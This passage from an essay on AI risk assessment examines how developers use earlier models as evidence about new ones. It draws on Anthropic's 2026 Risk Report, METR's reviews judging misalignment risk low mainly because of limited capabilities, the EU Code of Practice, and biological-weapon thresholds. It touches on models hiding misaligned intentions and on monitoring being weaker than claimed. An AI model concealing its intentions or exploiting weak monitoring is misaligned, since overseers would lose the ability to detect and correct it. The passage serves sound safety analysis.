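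Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses earlier models as evidence more cautiously. It claims that, given experience with prior Anthropic models, severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic supports the same conclusion with three other kinds of evidence: experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of those models themselves. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, the argument from prior models would fail first, and the conclusion would depend more on the tests of the new models.

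The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. The developer can, for example, skip the independent evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk. It must also have no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make it more dangerous.

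This is a much safer use of earlier models than Anthropic's intervals were, because the developer can draw conclusions only about models of similar or lower capability. A true scaling step would usually fail the benchmark condition. Quick benchmarks can still miss a single dangerous ability, as averages can. For models that do go further, the code calls for a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, and for an estimate of when the developer will exceed the highest risk level its models have reached so far. That estimate is a forecast, with all the difficulties of the forecasts already described.

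### Low risk because of limited ability

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August report, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

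The review was fairly light and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. A closer review could have shifted their judgement in either direction.

Their reason for judging the risk low matters more for the next model than the judgment itself. A finding that a model is well aligned might carry over to a successor made in the same way, but a finding that it is too weak to do much harm can't, because a scaling step is meant to remove that weakness. As in the earlier example of break-ins, the next model could cause many more incidents just by succeeding more often, even if the low-risk verdict on its predecessor was correct.

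A developer can renew the argument for each new model by showing that it is still too weak, but this has become harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged the model likely to be unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend. Because the tests could not set a limit, METR relied partly on the trend from earlier models, which is reasonable as long as the trend holds but cannot help detect a departure from it.

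By November, the safety margin looked smaller. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

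Biology raises the same difficulty, even without a scheming model. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. It already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. A test can place the current model below the threshold without indicating how much more capable the next one will be. The jump could be large if designing a new pathogen requires several skills at once.

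The first-critical-try argument's point about irreversible failure applies to misuse too, because an engineered pandemic could not be undone. Its point about hidden intentions doesn't apply, because people who want bioweapons have no reason to wait until a model is good enough to guarantee success, and many will try with whatever they can get. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says that Anthropic has already seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. Weaker models therefore give some warning of this danger. But a developer that blocks an attempt learns that somebody wanted the weapon, and learns much less about how close the model would have brought them to it.
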